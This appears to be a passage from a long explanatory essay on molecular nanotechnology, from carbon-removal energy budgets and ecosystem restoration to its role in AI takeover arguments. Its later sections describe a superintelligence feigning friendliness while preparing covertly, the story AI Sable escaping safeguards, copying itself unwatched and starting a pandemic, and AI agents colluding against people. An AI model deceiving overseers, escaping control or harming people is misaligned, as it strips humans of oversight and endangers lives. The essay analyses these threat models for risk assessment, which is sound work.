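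Charles Stross's *Accelerando* relies on more recognisable engineering. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a LessWrong post, collects the passages that describe how the world changes over several decades. AIs, companies and enhanced people do the work together, rather than a single god, and they mostly use molecular machines and enormous amounts of computing. Stross also adds some inventions that nobody knows how to build, such as a device that answers questions no ordinary computer can. The work includes dismantling Mercury. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, so doing it in ten years would need about 33,000 times as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth. Stross supplies this power by surrounding the sun with a cloud of machines.

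Even this civilisation does not restore Earth's ecosystems. It keeps most of the biosphere "wrapped in cotton wool and preserved for future examination", and small dragons nest in the Scottish Highlands. The LessWrong post's author thinks the real outcome would be worse than the one in the story. Neither novel explains how an AI would restore a damaged ecosystem.

### A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide

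Climate repair is the easiest test of the benevolent scenario, because the chemistry is simple and the target is fairly clear. Foresight Institute's *Healing the Planet* (2019) reports that speakers at a workshop on atomic precision that year called for removing a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over 50 years. That is most of the excess now in the atmosphere.

Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 per cent of the air, and physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to separate a dilute gas from a mixture. For each mole of gas it is

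W = RT ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and x is the fraction of the mixture that the gas makes up. For carbon dioxide this comes to about 20 kilojoules per mole, or 450 exajoules for a trillion tonnes. (An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and the world uses roughly 600 of them a year.) Existing air-capture plants use more than ten times the minimum. Stephen Gillett, who has written a book on nanotechnology and resources, told the workshop that industry wastes energy because it separates materials with heat, while kidneys and tree roots sort molecules at ordinary temperatures. He also pointed out a difficulty. The more selectively a filter grips its target, the harder it is to make it let go, so he suggested molecules that loosen their grip when light falls on them.

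The separated carbon dioxide still has to be stored. Turning it into solid carbon reverses combustion and takes at least 394 kilojoules per mole. For a trillion tonnes of the gas, that is about 8,900 exajoules, or some 15 years of the world's present energy use. This is about 20 times the energy needed for separation, so the total depends mainly on whether the machines make solid carbon or bury the gas.

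| Proposal | Product | Power | Claimed result | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells on the world's roads (1991) | Graphite | 4 terawatts | 10 billion tons a year | 126 exajoules a year |
| Solar cells on a tenth of US farmland (1991) | Graphite | about 24 terawatts, at the same efficiency | 300 billion tons in 5 years | 3,800 exajoules |
| Drexler (2009) | Stored carbon dioxide | 3 terawatts | All the excess in 10 years | 950 exajoules |
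| Freitas (2010) | Diamond | 28.6 terawatts | Clean air worldwide in about 30 years | up to 27,000 exajoules |

The 1991 proposals in *Unbounding the Future* pass the energy test with about 25 per cent to spare, but their quantities are out of date. The three authors expected about 300 billion tons of excess carbon dioxide, and today's excess is over 1,000 billion. The road scheme would need more than a century to remove today's excess, and people now emit about four times as much each year as it would remove. A few pages later, the authors also mistakenly treat the same 300 billion tons as pure carbon available for building houses, although carbon makes up only 27 per cent of carbon dioxide by weight.

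Drexler (2009), in *Knowledge Spreading*, needed far less energy because he proposed compressing and storing the gas. His total is about twice the minimum for separating a trillion tonnes. Compression would use perhaps another 200 exajoules, so his machines would have to be nearly 70 per cent efficient, which is demanding but physically possible. Freitas wanted to turn the carbon into diamond. The Foresight Institute's *New Freitas paper* gives the abstract of his plan, which calls for 143 billion "diamond trees" weighing 20 kilograms each and covering about 0.1 per cent of the planet's surface. Their combined weight would equal about 18 months of the world's steel production. The trees would also remove other pollutants. His energy budget leaves a threefold margin over the minimum for a trillion tonnes.

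### Fourteen hours of sunlight

A proponent can reply that 8,900 exajoules is not much on a planetary scale, since the Earth intercepts that much sunlight in about 14 hours. But collecting that energy would require a very large area of solar panels. Averaged over a year, including nights and clouds, a square metre of sunny ground receives about 200 watts, of which an ordinary panel turns about 40 into electricity. Doing the job in ten years would need 28 terawatts, and therefore about 700,000 square kilometres of panels. Drexler's gas storage would fit in a corner of Texas, as he said, but the panels would cover an area the size of the whole state. They would produce roughly a hundred times as much power as all the world's solar panels do now.

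The air also has to reach the machines. Capturing half of the carbon dioxide in the air that passed through them would mean processing about 60 per cent of the atmosphere's mass. In a steady wind of five metres a second, finishing in ten years would take a wall of filters ten metres high and long enough to circle the Earth four times. The process would produce about 120 cubic kilometres of graphite, enough to cover Texas to a depth of 18 centimetres. Gillett noted that carbon burns, so the graphite would also need protection from fire.

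These are large numbers, but a civilisation with cheap self-copying factories could manage them. Drexler (2013), in *Is Climate Change a Manufacturing Problem?*, expected carbon dioxide to come down "on a decadal time scale" once the technology existed, and added that the path to it "will not be short". The arithmetic supports his estimate of the clean-up time, but not the days or months of the digital god scenario. To make the graphite in two months, the machines would have to use 1 per cent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Ordinary panels would have to cover an area nearly the size of Asia, and even panels that converted half the light would need an area the size of Russia. An AI working that fast would destroy many of the ecosystems it meant to save, unless it put the collectors in orbit or on the open ocean.

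The sea would also slow things down. It has absorbed about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted, and it would release some of it as the level in the air fell. Returning the air to its pre-industrial state and keeping it there would therefore mean removing well over a trillion tonnes.

Trees already do this chemistry using sunlight they collect themselves. Tom Chi, a co-founder of Google X, told the 2019 workshop that 9,000 drones could plant 20 billion trees a year and remove about a trillion tonnes in 50 years, at a cost of $80 million a year. That is less than half a cent per tree, which seems too low, and the forest would cover an area the size of Brazil. Still, the time Chi's plan would take is within a factor of two of Freitas's, and it needs no new physics or chemistry.

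### What happens after the intruder has gone

Ecosystems are harder to repair than the air because their parts respond to one another. Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, is a good test of the idea behind ecosystem protectors. Sailors brought cats and rabbits there in the nineteenth century, and wildlife managers killed the last of the cats in 2000 to protect seabirds. Although the operation removed exactly the species it targeted, rabbit numbers then soared, and the rabbits stripped the hillsides where the birds nested. Ecologists still disagree about how much of this was due to the loss of the cats and how much to the declining effect of myxomatosis, the viral disease that had kept rabbit numbers down. Managers eventually had to remove the rabbits, rats and mice as well, at a cost of about A$25 million.

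A device that checks an animal's DNA before it strikes would avoid hitting the wrong species, but it could not show what the cats had been eating or what would happen if they stopped. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit acknowledged that biological control has had mixed results, citing myxomatosis in Australia as one example. They thought their devices would be safer because people could stop making them, which would make missteps "reversible". Ending production would eliminate the devices once they wore out, but it would not bring back a native plant that rabbits had eaten to extinction.

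Better forecasts would help, and here a superintelligence would have real advantages. It could put sensors everywhere and run far better models. In some systems, however, small errors grow exponentially, and this limits what better data can achieve. If an error starts at size δ₀ and grows at a rate λ, a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, which takes a time

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

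If errors in a population forecast double with every generation, a starting count that is wrong by one part in a million will produce a forecast that is wrong by 10 per cent after about 17 generations. Counting a thousand times more accurately extends this by only ten generations. Real communities can behave like this. In 2008 the ecologist Elisa Benincà and colleagues reported on plankton from the Baltic Sea that they had kept in a laboratory tank, under constant conditions, for more than six years. The species never settled into a steady pattern, and the team could predict their numbers only 15 to 30 days ahead.

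This is an argument against long-range forecasts of exact numbers, and many populations are much steadier than plankton. Someone who can intervene every day may not need a long forecast, just as a cyclist can stay upright without predicting every wobble. An AI with billions of sensors and devices could correct small deviations as they appeared, much better than any park ranger could. The method fails when a mistake cannot be undone, as with an extinction, or when its effects take decades to show. *Unbounding the Future* recommends testing each ecosystem protector in a terrarium, then in a greenhouse and then in a trial plot outdoors. That is sensible, but an outdoor trial of how an oak forest regenerates could take a century, however fast the AI thinks.

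Adding iron to the ocean is another simple chemical change with complicated results. Algae in some waters lack iron, so adding it makes them grow and take up carbon dioxide. Patrick Mellor, a biologist at the 2019 workshop, calculated that iron equal to 0.7 per cent of the world's annual steel production could offset 20 per cent of emissions. But much of the algae would rot near the surface and release the carbon, and some iron compounds would make the water more acidic. Perfect control over the iron atoms would not remove either problem, and it would be more useful to know where dead algae sink.

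### Species known from fragments

Drexler's most striking ecological promise was to bring back extinct species. His example was the quagga, a South African relative of the zebra that died out in the nineteenth century. Allan Wilson's group at Berkeley had recovered fragments of its DNA from a salted pelt in a German museum. Drexler argued that a dried skin contains billions of damaged copies of the same DNA, so a machine could compare them, work out the original sequence and build living cells around it.

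The argument is sound if the damage is random. If any given stretch of DNA survives in only one cell in a million, a skin with a billion cells still contains about a thousand copies of it. Comparing copies works less well when the DNA has broken into very short pieces, because genomes contain many near-identical sequences thousands of letters long, and a 50-letter fragment from one of them could belong in many places. A superintelligence could narrow the options by looking at the genomes of living relatives. That would work well for the quagga, which geneticists now class as a kind of plains zebra, and less well for an animal with no close living relatives.

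One pelt also holds the DNA of only one animal. If 5 per cent of a species' gene copies carried a certain variant, the chance of finding it in one animal is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10 per cent. Most of the rarer variants, including some that had protected the species from disease, would be missing. Even a superintelligent AI could not recover them if nobody kept a sample. It could invent substitutes, and the animals might thrive, but it would be designing a population more than restoring one. Young animals would also lack parents to show them where to migrate or what to eat.

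In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences presented wolf pups as dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits to grey wolf DNA, which differs from dire wolf DNA at millions of points. Many biologists replied that the pups were grey wolves with some dire wolf traits. Molecular machines might let an AI make all of the changes, which would answer that objection. People could still disagree about whether the result was the old species or a good copy, and about whether to release it into a landscape that has changed since the species died out.

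In advice that holds up well, Drexler urged people to freeze tissue from endangered species, as Barbara Durrant was doing at the San Diego Zoo, because future technology can only use information that somebody has saved.

### Which past to restore

Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit defined restoration as "returning land to what it was", but land has been in many different states. Mellor told the workshop that the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industry, 350 to 450 in the mid-Pliocene and 1,000 to 2,000 in the Eocene, around 50 million years ago. Ice was extensive for only about 15 per cent of Earth's history. That history alone gives no reason to prefer one of these levels. The good reasons to prefer 280 come from what people and other living things need now, since existing species, farms and coastal cities are adapted to something close to it.

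Choices about land are more contentious. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wanted robots to clear undergrowth, as he said natural fires once did, and bring back the "cathedral-like openness" of ancient forests. In much of North America, Indigenous people kept forests open by deliberately burning them. An AI told to restore such a forest would have to decide whether that burning was part of its natural state. It would also have to decide whether the dingo belongs in Australia, where people brought it several thousand years ago and where it now suppresses foxes and kangaroos. *Unbounding the Future* acknowledges that even its example of Africanised bees is awkward, because the bees they displace in the Americas are European.

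A superintelligence could help a lot with such disputes. It could show farmers, herders and conservationists what they would probably lose under each option, and it might find arrangements nobody had thought of. Some of the disagreement would remain, because people want different things from the same valley. One person may value the number of species in it, another its wildness, and a third the sheep her family has grazed there for generations. Some philosophers think such questions have correct answers that a better mind could discover. Even if they are right, an AI that imposed the answer would be governing people without their consent.

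The environmentalist Stewart Brand wrote in 1968 that "we are as gods and might as well get good at it". Brand (2009), in *We Are as Gods and Have to Get Good at It*, argued that climate change had made this a necessity and that planetary-scale solutions would involve forms of government that do not exist yet. The political scientist Lester Milbrath welcomed nanotechnology as a way to reduce waste, but warned that it could as easily destroy environments as nourish them. In a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, published online by the Foresight Institute, he wrote that controlling it would take more political skill than most nations have.

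## How the scenario has shaped thinking about catastrophic risk

Destroying something usually takes less knowledge than repairing it. To restore a forest, an AI would have to find out what the forest should contain, how to bring it back and whose wishes to follow, but to kill everyone it would need only one lethal method that works nearly everywhere and enough machines to use it. If the first four premises are true, the lethal half of premise 5 is therefore easier to believe than the benevolent half. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine replicators that shred living cells, and others that drift unnoticed through the air and release a poison on a timer. People could also die as a side effect if the machines took the planet's sunlight and raw materials for some other purpose.

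The scenario has probably influenced arguments about AI more than it has influenced nanotechnology, because it shows how a small head start could turn into permanent control.

### How a small lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The usual comparison is with the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Even that monopoly may not have been decisive, because the Americans had only a few bombs in the first year and the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army.

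The United States also never tried to use its monopoly to rule the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the things that hold people back would not hold back an AI. People hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing it all would hurt them more than a second fortune would help. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would take the bet if the odds were slightly better than even.

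Nanotechnology strengthens the argument because it multiplies so fast. If two rivals' machines both double in a time τ, and one side started a time L earlier, the leader will have

2^(L/τ)

times as many machines as its rival until something runs out. With Drexler's nanofactories, which double in about three hours, a lead of one day gives a 256-fold advantage. Robot factories that double every five weeks would need a lead of 40 weeks, or a little over nine months, to do as well. If they double only once a year, a six-month lead is worth a factor of 1.4, which a determined rival might overcome. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore claim that an AI with a lead of "mere months" in this technology could destroy all its competitors, human or artificial.

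An AI with assemblers could also prepare in secret. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his takeover scenario in four phases. People build an AI that helps to improve itself, the AI takes over the work of improvement, it prepares covertly while pretending to be friendly, and then it acts openly. The length of the covert phase depends on how much the AI has to build. If each step that outsiders could observe has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the AI, a plan with two such steps, ordering some proteins and getting someone to mix them, stays secret 81 per cent of the time. A plan with 20, including buying land and building factories, stays secret only 12 per cent of the time. An AI that needs mines and chip plants clearly has much more to hide, although the 10 per cent figure is invented and people who notice a plan may still fail to stop it.

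### Why alignment would have to work the first time

Alignment is the work of giving an AI goals that are compatible with human ones. Yudkowsky argues that engineers can't make superintelligence safe the way they normally make a technology safe, by watching it fail and fixing the fault. An AI too weak to defeat humanity has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is little evidence that its goals are safe. Once an AI is strong enough to win, a mistake in its goals would kill everyone. Methods developed on the weak AI therefore have to work on the strong one the first time.

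Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the problem of aligning a superintelligence is solvable in principle. In 2022 he wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. But scientists produce such textbooks by trying things and failing, and he expects the first serious failure with superintelligence to leave no chance to try again.

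Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the sharp line between a "before" and an "after". Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in this middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They have a stake in the answer, since they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar objection. He reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare tests on weaker AIs to testing a Mars probe only on Earth, but he finds no clear reason in their work to expect such a sharp break.

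Nanotechnology would give an AI a sudden jump in power. A week before finishing its first assembler, the AI controls little more than a laboratory bench, and a few weeks later it might control everything. If it needs robots and power stations instead, it could spend years able to do serious damage without being sure of winning.

Those years would help, though less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. An impatient AI, or one that overestimated its chances, would probably act early and get caught, while a patient one would wait. Developers who fix each failure they see could remove the reckless AIs and keep the patient ones, unless they also learn to detect bad goals in an AI that is behaving well. There will also be a first time that some AI is able to win, however gradually it gets there. That part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, though nanotechnology does affect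 how much people could learn beforehand.

### If the AI still needs people

Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a superintelligence would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replies that an AI that did this to a society like today's would probably doom itself. Its data centres run on a power grid that people operate. Its chips last five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with much of the knowledge in the heads of particular engineers. The AI might learn to do all of this, but it would have to practise before it could rely on its skills. People would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals.

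The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares about surviving, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An AI may also be able to salvage more than the argument assumes. Suppose everyone died and left one human-level AI on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new chip could run another copy of the AI. Solar panels last about 30 years, and the AI could use that time to build a simpler chip industry than today's, since it wouldn't have to compete on price.

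A rough calculation partly supports both sides. A high-end AI chip draws about 700 watts, and ordinary solar panels average about 40 watts per square metre, so each chip needs about 18 square metres of panels, which would fit on a house roof, plus batteries for the night. If a human-level mind can run on one chip, a small colony of AIs looks possible. But a cluster of 100,000 chips would need nearly two square kilometres of panels, and the grid that used to power it would probably fail within days or weeks of its operators' deaths. The AI would lose most of its computing power when it had the most to repair. It could avoid this by building the panels and robots first, but people might notice them.

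A superintelligence that still needed human workers could keep people alive and control them. It might steal money, break into computer systems, and hire or threaten whoever it needed. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence, mostly by forming alliances and breaking them, though it took him years and he already held a senior post. An AI's dependence on human workers could therefore delay human extinction without preventing a takeover.

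The delay still matters, partly because it gives the AI a reason to bargain. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, and let s be the share of what the AI wants that it could get by cooperating. If a failed attack gets it nothing, it does better by attacking only when

p > s

An AI with assemblers might have a 99% chance of winning if it attacked, so people would have to offer it almost everything not to. If its chance were 30%, an offer of a third might be enough. But the AI would need to trust the offer, and if it expected its chance of winning to rise, it could accept now and attack later. A bargain is more likely to last if people can keep that chance low by watching the AI closely, or if the AI expects its developers to replace it soon and can't wait.

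### Burning the chips

Yudkowsky has also used nanotechnology to explain what a friendly superintelligence would have to do. In 2022 he guessed that five more projects would gain the power to destroy the world within two years of the first. He concluded that even if a careful group got there first, it would need to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the specialised chips on which AI runs, by sending out nanomachines to find and destroy them. He says he doesn't advocate this, and chose it as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take.

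Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop the other projects. An AI that can design chip-destroying nanomachines and operate them in the open world can also kill everyone, so it has to be aligned before it is used. He knows of no act that escapes this dilemma and doubts that one exists.

The plan depends on speed as much as intelligence. If the AI's owners had to build factories and supply chains before they could act, they would reveal what they had, and the nearest government would probably seize it. Rival governments might act sooner. They could secretly corrupt the AI's training or attack its data centres, and they would have a strong motive to do so if they expected the AI to give its owners a decisive advantage. Belief in fast nanotechnology could therefore make conflict more likely even if the technology never worked.

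Fast nanotechnology would be the quickest way for a friendly AI to stop the others or for a hostile one to win. Without it, slower methods such as treaties have more time to work. Yudkowsky and Soares now favour a treaty themselves. As Kraus describes their proposal, governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

### A takeover without assemblers

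Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably have nanotechnology or something at least as powerful, but they say this guess "isn't critical" to the argument of their 2025 book. They think humanity would lose even if the superintelligence had no such technology. They therefore put the detailed analysis in the online supplement and wrote a takeover story in which the AI starts without a general ability to build things atom by atom.

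In Kraus's summary, the story's AI, Sable, gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic that lasts for years. It improves itself into a full superintelligence only after this, then invents microscopic self-copying factories, covers the Earth with power plants and launches probes into space. Nanotechnology therefore appears in the book only after the takeover. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, the authors confirm that the "tiny molecular machines" of Chapter 9 are molecular nanotechnology, and list them with artificial ribosomes and a method of extracting hydrogen from stars.

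They explain the slow start in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, another page of the supplement. They wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario. They think the story could realistically have jumped straight from the opening of Chapter 7 to the events of Chapter 9, but that readers would have found this less plausible.

In this order of events, engineered organisms take the place of the assemblers in older versions. They avoid the hardest part of premise 2, because cells already exist and copy themselves. But a pathogen can't build power stations, so an AI that released one would still need human workers or robots afterwards. A pandemic that weakened society over several years would therefore suit it better than one that killed everyone at once. The robot factories discussed earlier would eventually replace the human workers, but they would grow slowly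 enough that people would probably notice them.

Kraus mainly objects to how the people in the story behave. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no serious safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. He also notes that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, and that cheap models could scan a suspect AI's messages for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the other agents could collude with Sable, since nobody would know how to keep them loyal to humanity.

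Both objections concern how much time and attention people would have. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* agrees that extra time could matter, but only if people use it. It suggests that DNA laboratories could check every order for known dangers, and that governments could make the internet much harder to break into. These measures would help more against a takeover like Sable's than against one by an AI that already had assemblers.

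### What losing a mechanism should change

Some critics think Yudkowsky should be less confident of disaster if his best-known mechanism turns out not to work. One compared him to a passenger who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode and, when an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, says it will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger may be right, but people should trust his forecast a little less, especially if he has been talking about the boilers for years.

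Defenders switched to comparing a superintelligence to a brilliant saboteur on a ship. Blowing up the boilers is only one way he could sink it, and ruling that out leaves him all his other options. On this view, nanotechnology was only an illustration of the main argument, that a much more intelligent opponent will find some way to win.

How much evidence about one route to takeover should change the estimated risk depends on how likely the other routes are to work. Suppose a superintelligence has ten possible routes and needs only one to work. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their individual chances of failure.

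| Chances of the ten routes | At least one works | After ruling out the best or any one of equals |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 89% | 87% |
| 80% for the favourite, 5% for each of the others | 87% | 37% |

Someone in the first position barely needs to change their mind, but someone in the second should change it a lot. Yudkowsky has always said he is in the first, and there is some support for that, since pathogens, robots and bribery don't require assemblers. But he chose nanotechnology as his example because researchers had analysed its physical limits in unusual detail. If it turned out not to work, that would also be a reason to trust his judgement less about routes that nobody has analysed as closely.

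The routes are also connected. If slow experiments meant that an AI would need many years to build assemblers, they would also delay its work on new pathogens and new kinds of robot. Unless the AI could get round this problem, every physical route would be harder. Persuasion and computer hacking would be affected least. Doubts about premise 3 should therefore reduce confidence in a takeover within days more than confidence in one over decades.

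Another problem is that a detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one, even when it can't be. A takeover using nanotechnology, for example, can't be more probable than a takeover by any means at all, because the first is a special case of the second. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The invasion gave the first group a cause for the break that they could picture.

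A listener who finds the general danger convincing only after hearing about nanomachines may be making this mistake. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by dismissing the general claim because the nanomachines seem absurd. Calculations like the product of five probabilities at the start of this account apply only to the nanotechnology route, so they can't give the probability of catastrophe from AI. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the 2025 book on his blog Astral Codex Ten and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent, thinks it is reasonable to object that the general case for danger also depends on several uncertain assumptions. But he finds it hard to choose numbers that leave less than a 5 or 10 per cent chance of the full disaster within a decade. His figure is a personal judgement, and people who expect slower progress in AI can reasonably choose lower numbers.

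### What critics think it has cost

In 2013, someone who worked on new materials published "For FAI: Is 'Molecular Nanotechnology' putting our best foot forward?" on LessWrong. FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI. The writer agreed that a smarter-than-human AI could take over the world but was nervous about showing the literature to colleagues. *For FAI* argued that phrases such as "cracks protein folding" made the physics sound easy, and that a scientist who met the step from smart computers to nanobots too early would dismiss everything else as science fiction. It also argued that an AI could win by manipulating people and rigging elections, so the nanobots added an improbable detail without strengthening the case.

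Several readers agreed. One replied that molecular nanotechnology was only one of a dozen powerful technologies an AI might use. Yudkowsky later made the problem worse with the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which he seems to have coined in 2021. It sounds like an established scientific term, but a search would have found almost nothing except his own remarks and people quoting them. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement around AI risk, cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss that risk and called it "patently ridiculous".

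A concrete example helps people who can't see how software could hurt anyone, and a scientist's embarrassment is poor evidence about chemistry. But the 2013 post is still good advice on persuasion. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a takeover story that begins with computer crime and a disease.

Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of technology, made a broader complaint in his 2007 paper "If and Then". He objected to writers who say that certain consequences would follow if some technology were possible, and then discuss those consequences so earnestly that readers forget the "if". A remote possibility then starts to compete for attention with existing problems. In Nordmann's field, the neglected problems would include the safety of nanomaterials that companies were already selling.

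Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, collect several replies. Ribosomes and scanning microscopes suggest that atomically precise manufacturing is less speculative than it sounds. The philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that early attention is valuable because a field is easier to govern before scientists have built careers and institutions around it. She and Milan Ćirković also argued that an improbable event can deserve study if its consequences would be large enough. That last argument needs a limit, because it could justify studying any imagined disaster of sufficient size. It is strongest when the study is cheap, as research on the risks of molecular nanotechnology has been. Nordmann's warning about the forgotten "if" is harder to answer, and it gives anyone who plans around a first-try catastrophe a reason to keep checking whether the technology that would make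 it so sudden is actually coming.

The astrophysicist Adam Becker goes further in *More Everything Forever*, describing an "ideology of technological salvation" among some of the richest people in Silicon Valley. In his review on Soft Machines, Richard Jones summarises its principles as the beliefs that every human problem is really a technological one, that solving it will make somebody very rich, and that technology will eventually free people from ageing and death. Jones recognised the outlook from a Foresight Institute meeting he attended in 2005, where the participants included internet millionaires, senior military figures and the occasional congressman. He thinks its influence now reaches the top of the American government and directs huge sums of money.

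The charge fits the benevolent version of the scenario better than the lethal one. Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building the machine that is supposed to save everyone, which would cost rich investors a great deal. Barnett and colleagues make a version of the charge that does apply to Yudkowsky and Soares. They call the pair's method closer to theology than to science, because it reasons at length about beings that don't exist and makes no predictions testable on present systems. Commenters replied that some dangers would appear only in more capable AIs, so people have to reason about them in advance. That is true, but it makes the testable parts of the case more important. The nanotechnology half of the scenario has several such parts, including dated forecasts and measured error rates, and the dated forecasts have done poorly.

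### What funders and developers did

Open Philanthropy's review is one of the few attempts by a major funder to decide whether to fund work on atomically precise manufacturing as a global risk. It consulted five people, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. The most pressing danger it identified was cheap weapons. A nanofactory could make new kinds of drone or the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and a government might attack a rival to stop it from getting a nanofactory first. Drexler suggested that manufacturers could limit the factories to a range of products that excluded weapons.

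The people Open Philanthropy consulted thought that a close observer of the field was very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden dangerous advance, unless a government ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That conclusion made the subject less urgent, but it depended on humans doing the research at human speed, so it doesn't rule out the scenario in which a superintelligence does the work. Open Philanthropy listed possible grants for feasibility studies, policy research and monitoring, but was unsure whether faster progress in the field would be good or bad. The non-profit groups already working on it were tiny. The largest one listed, the Foresight Institute, had an income of about $814,000 in 2013.

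Umbrello and Baum made a qualitative assessment of the net effect that atomically precise manufacturing would have on society. They expected it to help the environment and space travel and to make nuclear disarmament easier, but also to help violent groups and speed up AI, which they counted as a harm. They leaned towards a net benefit, mainly because the technology could help with climate change, but called the result inconclusive.

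In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate who had spent the equivalent of nine months on the subject, argued that slightly more people should work on strategy for advanced nanotechnology. He put the chance of the technology arriving by 2040 at 4 to 5 per cent, or 1 to 2 per cent if it had to arrive before AI transformed the economy. On these figures, much of the near-term risk came from AI. He wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on strategy within three years. Over the previous five years, such work had amounted to at most half of one full-time job, while he guessed that between $10 million and $100 million a year was going into developing the technology. Snodin didn't want anyone to speed up that development, and he expected a long period of clear warning signs. He said his numbers were rough guesses, but the increase he wanted was small enough to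 be justified even if they were far off.

The companies that build the most capable AI systems concentrate on nearer dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for similar abilities. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control. Molecular nanotechnology is not a main category in the report or in any of the companies' frameworks.

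Leaving it out is a reasonable choice about what to measure, but we can infer little from that choice about whether the machines are possible. Testers can check whether a model helps someone break into a computer because they know what success looks like, but nobody knows what an early talent for designing nanofactories would look like. An AI that could invent one would probably trigger the warnings for automated AI research first, but those warnings are based on software work, where feedback comes quickly. They would not show whether the AI could also do the slow laboratory work that premise 3 treats as a minor delay. Someone would have to check that separately, by following the few laboratories trying to build with single molecules and seeing whether AI has begun to shorten the time between their results.
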